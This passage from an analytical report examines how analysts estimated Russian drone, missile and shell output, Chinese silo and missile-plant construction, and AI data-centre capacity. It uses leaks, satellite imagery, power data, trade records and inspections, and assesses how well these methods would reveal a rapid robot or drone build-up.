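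The leaked documents, which included blueprints, staffing tables and a production schedule, were the best evidence of what Russia planned, but they did not always show what it had done. The insider recalled that managers once bought some tables and spent a week photographing staff pretending to assemble drones, to convince the Defence Ministry that work had begun. Those photographs would also have misled an outside observer who stole them.

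### Forecasts and launches

In August 2023 the Institute judged that Alabuga was at least a month behind schedule and unlikely to deliver 6,000 drones by September 2025. Its reasons were that an internal memo recorded a delay of 37 days, specialists were hard to hire, and more than 90 per cent of the electronic parts came from the West.

Alabuga met the target about a year early. Albright, Anokhin and Faragasso (2024), in *Alabuga’s Production Rate of Shahed 136 Drones*, worked this out from the Ukrainian air force's counts of incoming drones:

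1. By the end of 2023, Russia had launched about 4,000 Shaheds.
2. It had launched some 1,100 of them before Alabuga delivered any, and Iran had sent Alabuga another 600 in pieces. That leaves 2,300 with bodies made at Alabuga between April and December, or 256 a month.
3. By the end of August 2024 the total was 7,550. The extra 3,550 in eight months come to 444 a month.

The method assumes that Russia launches every drone it makes. The authors warned that Ukraine misses some launches and that Russia had begun mixing in cheap decoys. Still, the launch count is fairly close to a separate production figure. *Russia lifts lid on secretive drone factory* (Sebastian, Cotovio and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier CNN report that Alabuga made over 5,700 Shaheds from January to September 2024, about a fifth more than the launches counted by 26 September. Some of the difference may be drones that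 Russia had built but not yet fired.

The Institute then projected that Alabuga could supply another 4,700 drones by September 2025 if it kept up its 2024 pace, though at 444 a month the figure would be over 5,300. This forecast was also too low. In June 2025 alone, Russia fired nearly 5,500 Shaheds and similar drones. The Kyiv Independent puts the total for 2025 at over 54,000, including decoys. Decoys made up 40 per cent of the launches in December, according to *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026). If that share held all year, Russia fired about 32,000 attack drones, nearly seven times the projected annual rate, although some came from a second plant.

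By early 2026 Alabuga was reportedly making more than 5,500 drones a month. Its output had doubled every seven or eight months since 2023, depending on how many of those drones were decoys. That is faster than the growth in Binder's model of a fully automated economy, even though Alabuga relied on teenagers and migrant workers. But it started from very little and could draw labour, money and Chinese parts from much larger economies.

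Serial numbers on wreckage gave a lower estimate of Russian drone production than launch counts did. In October 2023, a fragment of a Russian-made drone was found with the serial number 421. FDD's Long War Journal's *Drone Fragment Offers Clue About Russia’s Shahed-136 Production Rate* (2023) estimated from this that Russia had made at least 420 since early July, or 3.5 a day. Launch counts imply about 1,000 for the same four months. The article called its figure a likely floor. This caution was justified because a drone from a differently lettered series had already appeared. The two methods agree well for the drones made in Iran. Their serial numbers had reached 1,062 by May 2023, and the Institute counts about 1,100 launches before Alabuga's first deliveries.

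Over short periods, the number of drones launched is a poor guide to the number produced. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine* reports that Russia launched an average of 203 drones a day in July 2025 and 75 a day in early August, before a summit in Alaska. It suggests supply problems, preparations for a larger strike and politics as possible reasons for the drop, and only supply problems would mean that the factories had slowed.

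### What analysts could read from the site

Analysts used small clues to work out what was happening in the drone plant's buildings. Albright, Burkhard and Cheng, in *Satellite Imagery Update on Alabuga Shahed-136 Drone Factory*, compared roofs on a snowy morning in November 2023. Thick snow covered every roof in view except those of the two drone halls, which were evidently warm inside. In August 2024 over 200 cars stood outside a building that leaked documents had identified as the engine plant, far more than in June. Albright and Faragasso (2024), in *Imagery Update*, inferred from this increase that engine production had started.

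They saw no sign of a foundry and thought Alabuga might be buying its cast parts elsewhere. A year later, Russian television showed the plant making engines from aluminium bars, which surprised several experts. Albright then thought Alabuga might have furnaces or a small foundry after all.

Bermudez and colleagues relied heavily on walls and walkways to judge which buildings belonged to the plant. Builders extended the plant's security wall around two new halls in February 2025, which made it clear that the halls were part of the plant. Another pair of large buildings had stood nearby since 2019 with no visible connection to it. Covered walkways reached them in late 2024, and in November 2025 workers began to put up what looked like anti-drone netting over their roofs. The analysts thought it more likely than not that these buildings were heavily involved only after the netting work began.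 Russia was protecting the plant from Ukrainian attack, and that protection showed which buildings mattered. A country at peace would not need such netting, so analysts would not have this clue.

The 2026 images show the complex still growing, but news reports disagree about how much. A Radio Liberty comparison found that the zone grew by 340 hectares between May 2025 and May 2026, according to Ukrinform's *Alabuga Special Economic Zone, where Russia manufactures Shaheds, expands by 340 hectares*. In September, The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia expanding drone plant in Alabuga, satellite images show* (2026) cited a German newspaper's figure of over 1,000 hectares, which seems to include land set aside for later building. Zoria's *Russia built five more halls for the drones it assembles* (2026), published on 14 September, treated the halls as complete, but a Ukrainian article from the same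 day, BlackSeaNews' *Супутники зафіксували розширення «Алабуги»* (2026), reported that at least five were still under construction.

Building underground did not hide the work either. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia moves some Shahed production underground at Alabuga* (2026) describes workshops of about 42,000 square metres, designed to survive air attack. Satellites photographed them during construction. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Satellite images reveal two-layer defense system around Alabuga Shahed drone plant* (2026) reports that builders also began a double ring of towers around 18 May, probably to hold up nets, and that the Institute published its findings on 30 August.

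Russia's second Shahed line attracted much less attention than the one at Alabuga. It is in Izhevsk, at a site that an arms firm acquired in 2019 and first announced as a factory for nuclear power equipment, according to an article that Odessa Journal summarises. Seltzer and Caves wrote little about this programme in November 2024, although they could name Alabuga's suppliers.

### The official figures of late 2026

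Most current estimates of Russian drone production come from HUR, Ukraine's military intelligence agency. It believed Russia planned to make up to 11,000 attack drones in August 2026. In October it put output at 10,000 a month, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia's missile stockpile steady at pre-autumn levels despite wave of strikes* (2026). HUR puts the order for the whole year at more than 100,000, or an average of more than 8,300 a month, according to Katola's *Russia replaces its missiles as fast as it fires them* (2026). These numbers are compatible if output rose during the year.

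Estimates for the newer jet-powered drones vary more. *Russia builds 3,000 jet-powered Geran-4 drones a month to outrun Ukraine's interceptors* (Aris, 2026) reports that in August Ukraine's military intelligence agency, HUR, put output at about 3,000 a month. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Has 10,000 Attack Drones Stockpiled* cites another Ukrainian outlet's figure of 2,000.

In mid-November Ukraine's prime minister warned that Russia could launch 6,500 jet-powered drones that month (Myronyshena, 2026, *Russia could launch 6,500 jet-powered Shahed-type drones at Ukraine in November*). *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (Owl Insight, 2026), a newsletter that tallies night attacks, counted 6,421 drones of all kinds in November, about 44 per cent of them jet-powered. That makes roughly 2,800 jet-powered drones, less than half the number in the warning. The tally's missile figures are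 inconsistent, with at least 159 launched and at least 194 shot down. But the daytime attacks it leaves out would have to be very large to close the gap.

The prime minister was describing what "could" happen, and a warning that prompts allies to send interceptors has served its purpose even if the drones never arrive. Such figures are still useful, but an analyst should treat them as claims from an interested party.

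### Russian missiles and shells

Early in the war in Ukraine, officials underestimated how long Russia's missiles would last. In March 2022 a senior Pentagon official thought Russia was running out of precision-guided weapons. That October Ukraine's defence minister published a tally in which Russia had 609 of its 1,844 modern missiles left, which meant it had used about 160 a month since the invasion. At that rate, 609 missiles would last less than four months if Russia made no more, ten months if it made 100 a month, and indefinitely if it made 160. The prediction depended almost entirely on how many missiles Russia was making, and outsiders knew much less about that than about how many it was launching.

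Wreckage soon provided some evidence of Russian missile production. Conflict Armament Research, a British group that traces weapons, examined pieces of cruise missiles that Russia fired at Kyiv on 23 November 2022. Markings showed that Russia had finished one missile between July and September and another in October or November, so its factories were still working well after Western countries had banned exports of the electronics in the missiles. Russia had fired the second missile within weeks of making it, which suggested that reserves were thin. The markings could not show how many missiles Russia was making.

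By November 2026, HUR estimated that Russia could produce over 200 ballistic and cruise missiles a month, up to 110 of them ballistic (Heins, 2026, *Russia has capacity to produce over 200 ballistic, cruise missiles per month*). It also estimated that Russia had up to 700 ballistic missiles in stock. Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month* (2026) reports that Russia launched 121 ballistic missiles in February and 107 in the first 20 days of July, more than HUR's earlier production estimate of up to 100 a month. This does not contradict the estimate, because launches can exceed production until the stock runs out.

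Estimates of Russia's artillery shell production kept rising. Western intelligence services had expected Russia to make about a million a year. By September 2023 Western officials thought it was heading for two million, and in March 2024 a NATO estimate put it at about three million. Estonia's foreign intelligence service put output in 2025 at around seven million, but that figure included mortar bombs, rockets and tank rounds. Part of the increase therefore comes from a change in what people were counting, as with German aircraft in 1939. Shells are small, they come from plants that have made them for decades, and there is no public running count of them, so outsiders have no independent total to check these estimates against.

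### China's silos and missile plants

In late June 2021, Jeffrey Lewis and Decker Eveleth of the Middlebury Institute, a graduate school in California, reported finding 119 nearly identical construction sites in the desert near Yumen, in western China. The sites were for long-range missile silos, and inflatable domes covered many of them. Work had started in about March 2020, roughly 15 months before the public learned of it.

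Analysts found the next two silo fields much sooner after work began. In July Matt Korda and Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists reported a field near Hami, where work had begun in about March. It had domes over 14 silos and cleared ground for 19 more, out of about 110 planned. In August Rod Lee, of a US Air Force research institute, found a third field in Inner Mongolia that was only three or four months old. After Yumen, analysts knew what the domes looked like and how they were spaced, so they could search for them. US Strategic Command said the public was discovering what the command had been saying all along, so the government had probably found the fields sooner.

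All three reports came out before China finished the silos. The Pentagon says China completed at least 300 of them in 2022. China has loaded missiles into them more slowly, or at least less visibly. In late 2025 the Pentagon thought that China had probably loaded more than 100. An observer who assumed that every silo held a missile would therefore have overestimated the number of loaded missiles by a factor of up to three, more than four years after the silos were discovered.

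Missile factories are harder to interpret than silos. In November 2025 CNN compared images of 99 Chinese sites linked to missile manufacturing and found that 65 had expanded since 2020. Some of the construction was already years old, though specialists had written about individual plants earlier. New halls show that China wants to make more missiles, make larger ones or replace old workshops. Outsiders can't tell monthly output from the buildings, and China isn't firing the missiles in a war where the country under attack could count them.

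### An annex in North Korea

A clear picture of a weapons plant may explain little about it. One example is North Korea's Chamjin missile factory, which lies in a guarded valley near Pyongyang and dates back to at least the 1960s. *Mysterious annex at North Korean missile plant has analysts puzzled* (Höller, 2025) describes renewed activity in the factory's neglected western half. The largest hall got a new roof in November 2023. In July 2024, builders demolished three other halls, laid foundations for bigger ones, and added an annex to the hall with the new roof.

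The article appeared a year after the main work began. By then analysts could date each step, and they knew the plant well because state media had published photographs of leaders visiting it and a Burmese delegation had reported in 2008 that it was making Scud missiles. They still could not say what the annex was for. Much of the plant is in tunnels, so even the size of the new halls is weak evidence of what it can make.

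### Ukraine's scattered workshops

Ukraine has spread its drone production across many firms rather than concentrating it at one site like Alabuga. It had a handful of drone makers when Russia invaded, and by 2025 officials counted about 500. They put output at about 2.2 million drones in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, mostly small ones for use near the front, and planned more than 7 million for 2026. Four million drones a year from 500 firms is an average of 22 a day each. The largest firms make far more than that, so many of the others make fewer and could fit in a basement or on one floor of an office block.

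Most of the sites that Russia is known to have found are large. In 2025 it repeatedly hit a drone plant that the Turkish firm Baykar was building near Kyiv, and it also hit an American-owned electronics factory in western Ukraine. That August, Russia's security service claimed that strikes had destroyed missile-making sites in two regions. Neither side publishes a full list of the workshops Russia has hit, so outsiders can't calculate what share of Ukraine's workshops it has found.

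Ukraine's rising output suggests that Russia hasn't found most of the drone workshops, but Russia might know where a workshop is and decide that it isn't worth a missile. A small first-person-view drone costs about $500, so an average workshop turns out some $11,000 worth a day, while a cruise missile costs a million dollars or more. A strike is even less worthwhile if the owner can move the benches to another basement within a week.

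By spreading out production, Ukraine has hidden where it makes its drones much better than how many it makes. Ukrainian officials announce the totals to reassure the public and attract foreign orders, and Russian troops can see roughly how many drones are attacking them.

### How soon and how well, by product

| Product | When outsiders noticed | How well they measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range drones (Russia) | Deal: within weeks. Factory: 10 months after fitting-out began | Past output fairly well, from launches. Forecasts were several times too low |
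| Missiles (Russia) | Markings revealed new production within weeks | Monthly estimates come mostly from Ukraine. Predictions of empty stocks failed |
| Artillery shells (Russia) | Estimates doubled only after a year and a half of war | Poorly, with large differences in what counts as a shell |
| Missile silos (China) | 15 months for the first field, 3 to 5 for the others | Silos very well, loaded missiles poorly |
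| Missile plants (China, North Korea) | From a year to several years | Buildings only |
| Small drones (Ukraine) | At once, from official announcements | National totals from the government, individual workshops hardly at all |

These builders mostly made little effort to hide. Russia showed Alabuga on television in July 2025, and its director boasted of making nine times as many drones as originally planned. China dug its silos in a regular grid in open desert. A builder that wanted secrecy would probably have gained more time than the table suggests, as the Soviet biological weapons programme did.

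The war also made measurement far easier than it would be in peacetime. If Russia had put all its drones into storage, the Institute would have had no launches to count or wreckage to examine. It would still have had the leaked plan, which called for 2,430 workers in two halls to build 226 drones a month in 2024. By early 2026 Alabuga had finished housing for about 20,000 workers, and the halls whose sizes Bermudez and colleagues give had 4.3 times the original floor space. Scaling up the plan by floor space gives just under 1,000 drones a month, and by housing about 1,900. Both are well below the reported figure of more than 5,500, though some of those may have been decoys, which are simpler to build.

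## What satellites, power data, trade records and inspectors can establish

A peacetime observer has no launches or wreckage to study, so has to rely on the factories, their inputs and the people who know about them. The table gives a rough judgement of how much an observer could learn from each source about a large robot or drone plant.

| Source | Existence | Identity | Quantity | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
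| Optical satellites | Usually | Rarely alone | Floor space | No |
| Radar satellites | Usually, even through cloud | Rarely alone | Floor space | No |
| Thermal satellites | Whether a building is in use | Rarely alone | Perhaps working hours | No |
| Electricity data | Large users only | Rarely | Roughly, for power-hungry products | No |
| Trade records | If equipment is imported | Type of part | Upper limit, if a key part is imported | No |
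| Permits and job advertisements | Where published | Often | Planned capacity | Seldom |
| Human sources | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Inspectors | Declared sites | Yes | Yes | Seldom |

### What satellites can see

Optical satellites record reflected sunlight, and in the sharpest commercial images each pixel covers a square of ground 30 centimetres or less across. In the free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, each pixel is ten metres across. One of the original halls at Alabuga, at 38,000 square metres, would cover about 380 Sentinel-2 pixels, enough to show when builders cleared the ground and put on the roof. A parked car is smaller than one Sentinel-2 pixel but covers about 90 pixels in a 30-centimetre image, so an analyst can use the sharper images to count cars, trucks and the larger fans on a roof.

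BlackSky, an American satellite company, can photograph a site up to 15 times a day between dawn and dusk, according to a paper by its own researchers, McVicar, Avant and colleagues (2025), in *Smartflow*. That is far more often than needed to follow a building that takes six months to put up, but it helps only if the observer already knows where to look. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives commercial prices of roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. Even at $15, photographing a country the size of China once would cost about $144 million. Large governments have their own satellites, but they too must choose where to point the sharpest ones.

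Cloud blocks optical images. Radar satellites send out microwave pulses and record the echoes, so they work through cloud and at night, and the best commercial ones resolve details of about 25 centimetres. Radar images are harder to read, though. *SpaceNet 6* (2020) tested a program that outlined buildings in radar images, and scored it with

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

where $P$ is precision, the share of the program's detections that are right, and $R$ is recall, the share of real buildings that it finds. A perfect program scores 1, and this one scored 0.21. A program that found 21 per cent of the buildings and was right in 21 per cent of its detections would get the same score. It was only a starting point for other researchers to improve on, and a similar program for optical images had done about as badly a few years earlier.

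Thermal satellites measure heat, which can show whether a building is in use. HotSat-2, which the British company SatVu launched in March 2026, has a resolution of up to 3.5 metres, so it could easily pick out a single hall. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) points out that data centres may stay at nearly the same temperature all day because their chips never stop. A robot plant that ran around the clock might do the same, so an observer could confuse the two, but might also learn that the plant was running at night. The Federation of American Scientists lists thermal images of data centres as a subject for future research, so it is too early to rely on thermal images to measure output. Night-light images look even less promising, because a plant without people needs little lighting.

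Stockpiles are the hardest thing to measure from above, because satellite images show the size of a warehouse but not how full it is. Ten million boxed drones of ten litres each, stacked five metres high, would cover 20,000 square metres, about half of one of those Alabuga halls.

### Two data centres from above

Data centres offer the closest thing to a recent test of these methods. They are large and companies build them quickly. Outsiders can also check some of their estimates against figures from the owners and power companies. The Federation of American Scientists studied two data centres.

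One was at Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, where the developer Khazna planned 20 halls with a total capacity of 100 megawatts. An image from May 2024 shows storage units and two fenced yards, but an outsider could not have told from it that a data centre was planned. Khazna announced the project on 15 October and said that work had begun. A free Sentinel-2 image from the day before confirms that it had.

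The developer's later claims were less reliable. On 21 April 2025 it said that the steel structures were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in late August. Khazna had also promised to start operating by the third quarter of 2025, then moved the end of the first phase to December 2026. Images worked well for detecting this kind of exaggeration because the analyst already knew the location, product and planned size, and needed only to check how far the work had got.

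The other case was Colossus, the data centre that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee, where the analyst tried to identify equipment and estimate power. The local utility had published a satellite image marking an 8-megawatt substation and the site of a 150-megawatt one. A third substation looked about as large as the second, so it could probably supply 150 megawatts too. The utility's announcement of another 150 megawatts for the site supports this. An estimate from the cooling equipment was much less precise, at 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published figure of 300.

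Colossus also shows why permits need checking. Local authorities had offered xAI permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs from a hired aeroplane in April 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra ones, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

### Mapping the world's AI computing

Epoch AI has applied similar methods to far more sites. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out the process, which runs roughly like this:

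1. Learn of a site from news, company statements, social media or existing databases.
2. Find it in satellite images by looking for outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a substation.
3. Count the cooling units and their fans, and use manufacturers' specifications to estimate how much heat they can remove. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so this gives the site's power capacity.
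4. Divide the power by what each chip and its supporting equipment need. A site with 100 megawatts for computing, and chips that each need 1.74 kilowatts in total, could hold about 57,000 of them.

At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The cooling-water flow listed in a permit gives almost exactly the same figure. Epoch AI estimates that its figure for a site's computing power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 per cent of the time. Errors at new sites could be larger, because Epoch AI checked its model partly against data it had also used to adjust the model.

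The estimate also depends on recognising the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building that size. They caught the mistake because they knew roughly how much power such a building could use, but a similar mistake about an unfamiliar kind of factory might go unnoticed.

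Epoch AI's map of AI data centres has grown quickly. In November 2025, *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* covered 13 large American sites with about 15 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity. By September 2026 the map covered 86 sites and 44 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The figure for 3 December 2026 is 46 per cent, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. The map could therefore be missing between about 20 and 70 per cent of the total, even though owners in this industry mostly announce what they build.

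Most of the sites are in the United States, where permits are often public, but the method can work elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses images, the cooling model and company disclosures to estimate that a site in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of computing equipment. The map is most likely to miss sites under 100 megawatts, which attract little news but could add up to a lot of computing. The researchers also have trouble with Amazon's standard buildings, which can hold tens of thousands of chips without obvious fans outside. Even when they have measured a site well, they may not know which AI company is using the chips. Similarly, observers of a dual-use factory might not know whether the army was the customer.

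Epoch AI can estimate its coverage because it has a separate estimate of how many AI chips companies have sold. An observer looking for secret drone plants would have no such total, so it might find 50 plants without knowing whether that was most of them or a tenth.

### How far this carries over to robot plants

Satellites can photograph a robot plant at least as easily as a data centre, and the stages of construction look much the same, from clearing and foundations to steel and roof. Satellite images should therefore reveal large new plants, and progress at known ones, about as well as they do for data centres. It is harder to tell from the images what a plant makes.

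Scher and Thiergart warn that satellite images may not distinguish data centres from other industrial buildings, though cooling equipment could help identify them. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) expect satellites and other methods that don't need a rival's cooperation to show only the "broad shape" of its activities. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts can find even very large data centres without prior leads, because the buildings may look too generic.

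Robot factories have no external feature as distinctive as the rows of fans and generators at data centres. The same organisation advises that a large building with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse. A robot factory would look the same, so a rule that works well for identifying data centres would misclassify robot factories as warehouses.

Sites are much easier to find when analysts know roughly where to look and what similar sites look like. After The New York Times reported that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI searched images of the county and found freshly cleared land and buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. A builder that repeated one factory design across a country would be open to the same kind of search, but only once analysts had identified the first plant, as China was after they had seen its first silo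 field.

It is much harder to estimate how many robots a plant makes than how much computing a site can do. Computing capacity is closely tied to the heat a site gives off, but floor space is a poor guide to robot output. Figures for output per square foot at humanoid plants differ more than 200-fold, though some are only targets. Nothing like Epoch AI's factor of 1.4 exists for robots yet.

Data centres also run at a steadier rate than drone plants, whose output depends heavily on how many shifts they run. A data centre's average power use is typically 60 to 80 per cent of capacity, according to Epoch AI's *data centers*.

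Analysts can sometimes see more of a building before its roof goes on. The Federation of American Scientists suggests estimating the number of computer racks in a data hall from its foundations. A factory's foundations might also show where heavy presses or casting machines will go, though they wouldn't show light assembly benches. If robots build quickly, the foundations may be visible for only weeks.

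### Searching images by machine

No team of people could look through every image of a large country, so researchers have trained programs to do it. An American intelligence research agency, IARPA, funded a programme to detect heavy construction automatically. Crall, Greenwell and colleagues (2024), in *GeoWATCH for Detecting Heavy Construction in Heterogeneous Time Series of Satellite Images*, describe one of the resulting systems. It works in two stages:

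1. The program combines each satellite's images from a whole year into one, which removes most clouds. It scores every point for signs of construction at a resolution of ten metres, and drops sites smaller than 7,200 square metres, about the size of a football pitch.
2. It then examines the remaining sites at two metres, and estimates when workers prepared the ground, when they built, and when they stopped.

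This method suits a search through old images, but it is less suited to spotting a surge because its first stage combines a year's images. If the program needs most of those images before it flags a site, a robot factory built as fast as factories in China may already be running. Combining images over shorter periods would give earlier warning, but more cloud would remain in the combined images and the program would make more mistakes.

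McVicar and colleagues built another detector for the same programme, trained to pick out large industrial and commercial buildings and ignore family houses, roads and sports fields. Their example pictures, from Florida and New Zealand, include sites where workers were still clearing land. The paper gives no error rates, so it is hard to say how often the detector would miss a factory or raise a false alarm. Both systems reach only the first level of detection, because they can't tell a drone plant from another large commercial building, such as a furniture warehouse.

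Software can search satellite images of large areas quickly, so speed is not the main problem. *Globally-scalable Automated Target Recognition (GATR)* (2020) reports a search of Pennsylvania's 119,000 square kilometres for fracking wells, which took two hours on one graphics processor and returned 3,200 detections. At that rate, the same processor could search an area the size of China in about a week. A search for aircraft in Crimea took 12 hours because recognising them requires sharper images.

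The results depend heavily on how closely the task resembles the program's training data. *Globally-scalable Automated Target Recognition (GATR)* reports one test with a recall of 90 per cent and a precision of 85 per cent. *Deep Learning for Recognizing Mobile Targets in Satellite Imagery* (2020) reports an F1 score of 93 per cent for finding excavators at one airport construction site, but the best entry in xView, an open contest with many kinds of object, scored 30 per cent. These results are old, and current programs are certainly better, but there would still be few examples of a new type of weapons plant to train them on.

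High precision in a test can also be misleading, because test images usually contain many examples of what the program is meant to detect. Secret weapons plants are much rarer, so a larger share of the alarms in a real search would be false. The Federation of American Scientists calls automatic detection of data centres "primarily conceptual at present", even though data centres have more distinctive equipment than robot factories. For now, these programs are most useful for choosing which sites people should examine.

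### Electricity

Data from power companies, grid operators and substations can also help find large industrial sites. This works quite well for AI, since 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts, by Scher and Thiergart's estimate. They think a cluster of 5,000, which draws about 6 megawatts, would probably be too small to find this way.

Even a large robot assembly plant could need only about 2 megawatts for its robots and servers, on Binder's assumptions. Presses, ovens and casting machines would add to that, but civilian car plants use them too. The steel and aluminium works that supply the factories use far more power, but they also supply other customers, so a rise in their power use would show that industry was expanding but not what it was making.

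In a country that publishes no grid data, an observer might have to infer a site's power use from transformers and power lines. A substation's capacity is at best an upper limit on that use, because builders may install more than they need at first. Substations in China and hot countries are also often indoors, which can hide the equipment from view even if nobody intended to conceal it.

Electricity data are most informative when the observer knows what a facility is supposed to contain. Scher and Thiergart suggest comparing a data centre's actual power use with what its declared chips should need. Inspectors could make the same kind of comparison at a robot plant and ask about any large difference, but they would first need a reliable figure for the energy used to make each robot.

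### Trade records, permits and job advertisements

Customs records could show equipment bound for a factory before production starts. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposes using such records to track key components for AI data centres. In a robot build-up, machine tools would be an obvious thing to track, because the builder would need many more of them early on. If the builder imports them, the exporting countries' records will show the sales even if the builder stops publishing its own.

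Trade records usually classify goods too broadly to identify a robot plant. In the international customs system, precision reducers fall under a heading that also covers ordinary gears, gearboxes and ball screws. Company invoices and shipping documents are more specific, but outsiders see fewer of them.

Suppose exact figures show that a country that makes no reducers has raised its imports of them from 200,000 to a million a year. At ten per humanoid, the extra 800,000 would be enough for 80,000 humanoids. But they could instead go into about 130,000 factory arms with six joints each, or into a warehouse as spares. The imports therefore set only an upper limit on how many humanoids the country could be making, and they would not set even that if it also made reducers at home.

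Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking AI chips rather than data centres, because fewer than 20 factories make the chips. Reducers are probably the nearest equivalent for humanoids, but they are much easier to make than advanced chips, so a determined builder could open new plants. Small drones use motors, cameras and batteries that many civilian industries buy in huge numbers, so watching one supplier would reveal very little.

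Permits can reveal who owns a site and its planned capacity. American data centres usually need air-quality permits for their diesel generators, and the applications often include the owner, the address and blueprints. For the buildings at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI compared six estimates from different kinds of evidence, which ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and settled on 147. Agreement between sources is more reassuring when each has a different origin than when a newspaper, a database and a permit all repeat the company's own plan.

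Permits can also become outdated when plans change. Microsoft paused construction of the second phase of Fairwater in January 2025, so anyone relying on the permits would have expected the extra capacity too soon. A secret military plant is unlikely to have public permits, but a civilian plant that the state intends to convert later might have a full set.

Job advertisements may name a product or skill that a photograph can't show. They are weak evidence of quantity, since a company can advertise one job many times, or hire without advertising, through friends and universities. An automated plant would need fewer recruits, but unusual demand for specialists in a field such as motor control could still be a useful lead, as job advertisements were at Alabuga.

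### People who know

Human sources can provide evidence on all four levels, including purpose. An engineer may know the product and the production target, while an official may know why the government wants it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence as three separate ways to check an agreement about AI, and satellite images as a less robust supplement. The three methods need no new technology, but their success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

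The chance of a leak depends heavily on how many people know about a secret plant. Suppose each of them has a 1 in 1,000 chance of telling a foreign government in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one talks within a year is then 99 per cent if 5,000 people know and 18 per cent if 200 do. These figures are only illustrative, because real people influence and watch one another, and most assembly workers know little about the programme as a whole.

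A human source can also lie or sincerely repeat a rumour. Baker and colleagues note that it is hard to convince third parties with secret intelligence. A government that learned of a surge from one spy might be sure enough to spend more on its own defences, but struggle to persuade allies to do the same without exposing the spy.

### Inspectors at the gate

Inspectors can count items that satellites can't see. The best model for inspecting weapons production is the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres.

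The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the longer-range SS-25, whose first stage looked similar. The Soviets assembled SS-25s at Votkinsk, west of the Urals, and the Americans wanted to be sure that no SS-20s left the plant inside SS-25 canisters. From 1988, up to 30 American inspectors at a time watched the plant around the clock. Soviet inspectors had the same right at a former missile-motor plant in Utah. The checks at Votkinsk worked roughly as follows:

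1. The plant had a marked perimeter, and any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile had to leave through one monitored gate. Inspectors could patrol the perimeter, and sensors covered the smaller exits.
2. Inspectors weighed and measured vehicles. They let those that were too small or light pass without a search.
3. They could look inside larger vehicles, and use an X-ray machine on part of a missile in its canister to tell one type from the other.
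4. Up to eight times a year, they could have a canister opened.

The X-ray machine let the Americans check the missile without learning everything about its design. Harack and colleagues credit the treaty's success partly to such equipment, whose development began years before the signing. The arrangement lasted 13 years, and a later treaty, START, also used gate monitoring.

It worked because an SS-20 was about 16 metres long and the Soviets assembled such missiles in very few places. Humanoid robots would be harder to monitor, but the task might still be manageable. If 20 plants made ten million robots a year, each plant would send out about 1,400 a day, or nine truckloads. Thirty inspectors per plant would total 600, and scanners could do much of the counting.

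Small drones would be much harder for inspectors to track. The hypothetical plant described at the start makes 160,000 drones a year, which would fill only about 20 trucks. Dozens would fit in the boot of a car, so inspectors would have to check nearly every vehicle and bag. If production were spread over 500 firms, as it is in Ukraine, INF-style monitoring would require 15,000 inspectors.

Random checks could reduce the inspectors' work. If 5 per cent of trucks carried undeclared drones, opening eight trucks at random would give a 34 per cent chance of finding at least one of them, and opening 60 would give a 95 per cent chance. Such checks might deter large-scale cheating at a declared plant, but they would not detect drones leaving a plant that the inspectors didn't know about.

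An agreement would therefore need a way to look for undeclared plants. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes finding AI chips by combining supply records, power data, intelligence, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses satellite images to check what states declare and to plan its visits (*Verification methods for international AI agreements*). Under a similar system for robots, inspectors could visit buildings whose purpose was unclear from satellite images. Refusing to let them in would be a reason for suspicion, though a state might also refuse in order to protect ordinary military secrets.

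Harack and colleagues note that proving something is absent often requires an exhaustive search, and that small objects are easier to hide. They rate agreements to regulate AI-enabled weapons as having "very limited" verifiability today, and only "limited" after five years of serious effort. Part of the difficulty is checking how such weapons behave, which simple production limits would not require. But a limit on attack drones would still need a definition of an attack drone, which is difficult because a civilian drone could leave the factory legally and be fitted with an explosive elsewhere. A limit on all drones of a certain size would be easier to verify, but it would restrict a large civilian industry.

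Inspectors would also have to be in place before the surge. The INF negotiations took six years, including a long interruption. In that time, a builder that doubled its output every year would increase it 64-fold.

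## Whether AI favours the builder or the observer

That 64-fold rise comes from a simple rule. If output doubles every $T$ months and the observer takes $L$ months to recognise the build-up, output will by then have grown by a factor of

$$2^{L/T}$$

The table shows this factor for several lags and doubling times.

| Detection lag | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 6 months | Doubling every month |
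|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.4 | 2 | 64 |
| 12 months | 2 | 4 | 4,096 |
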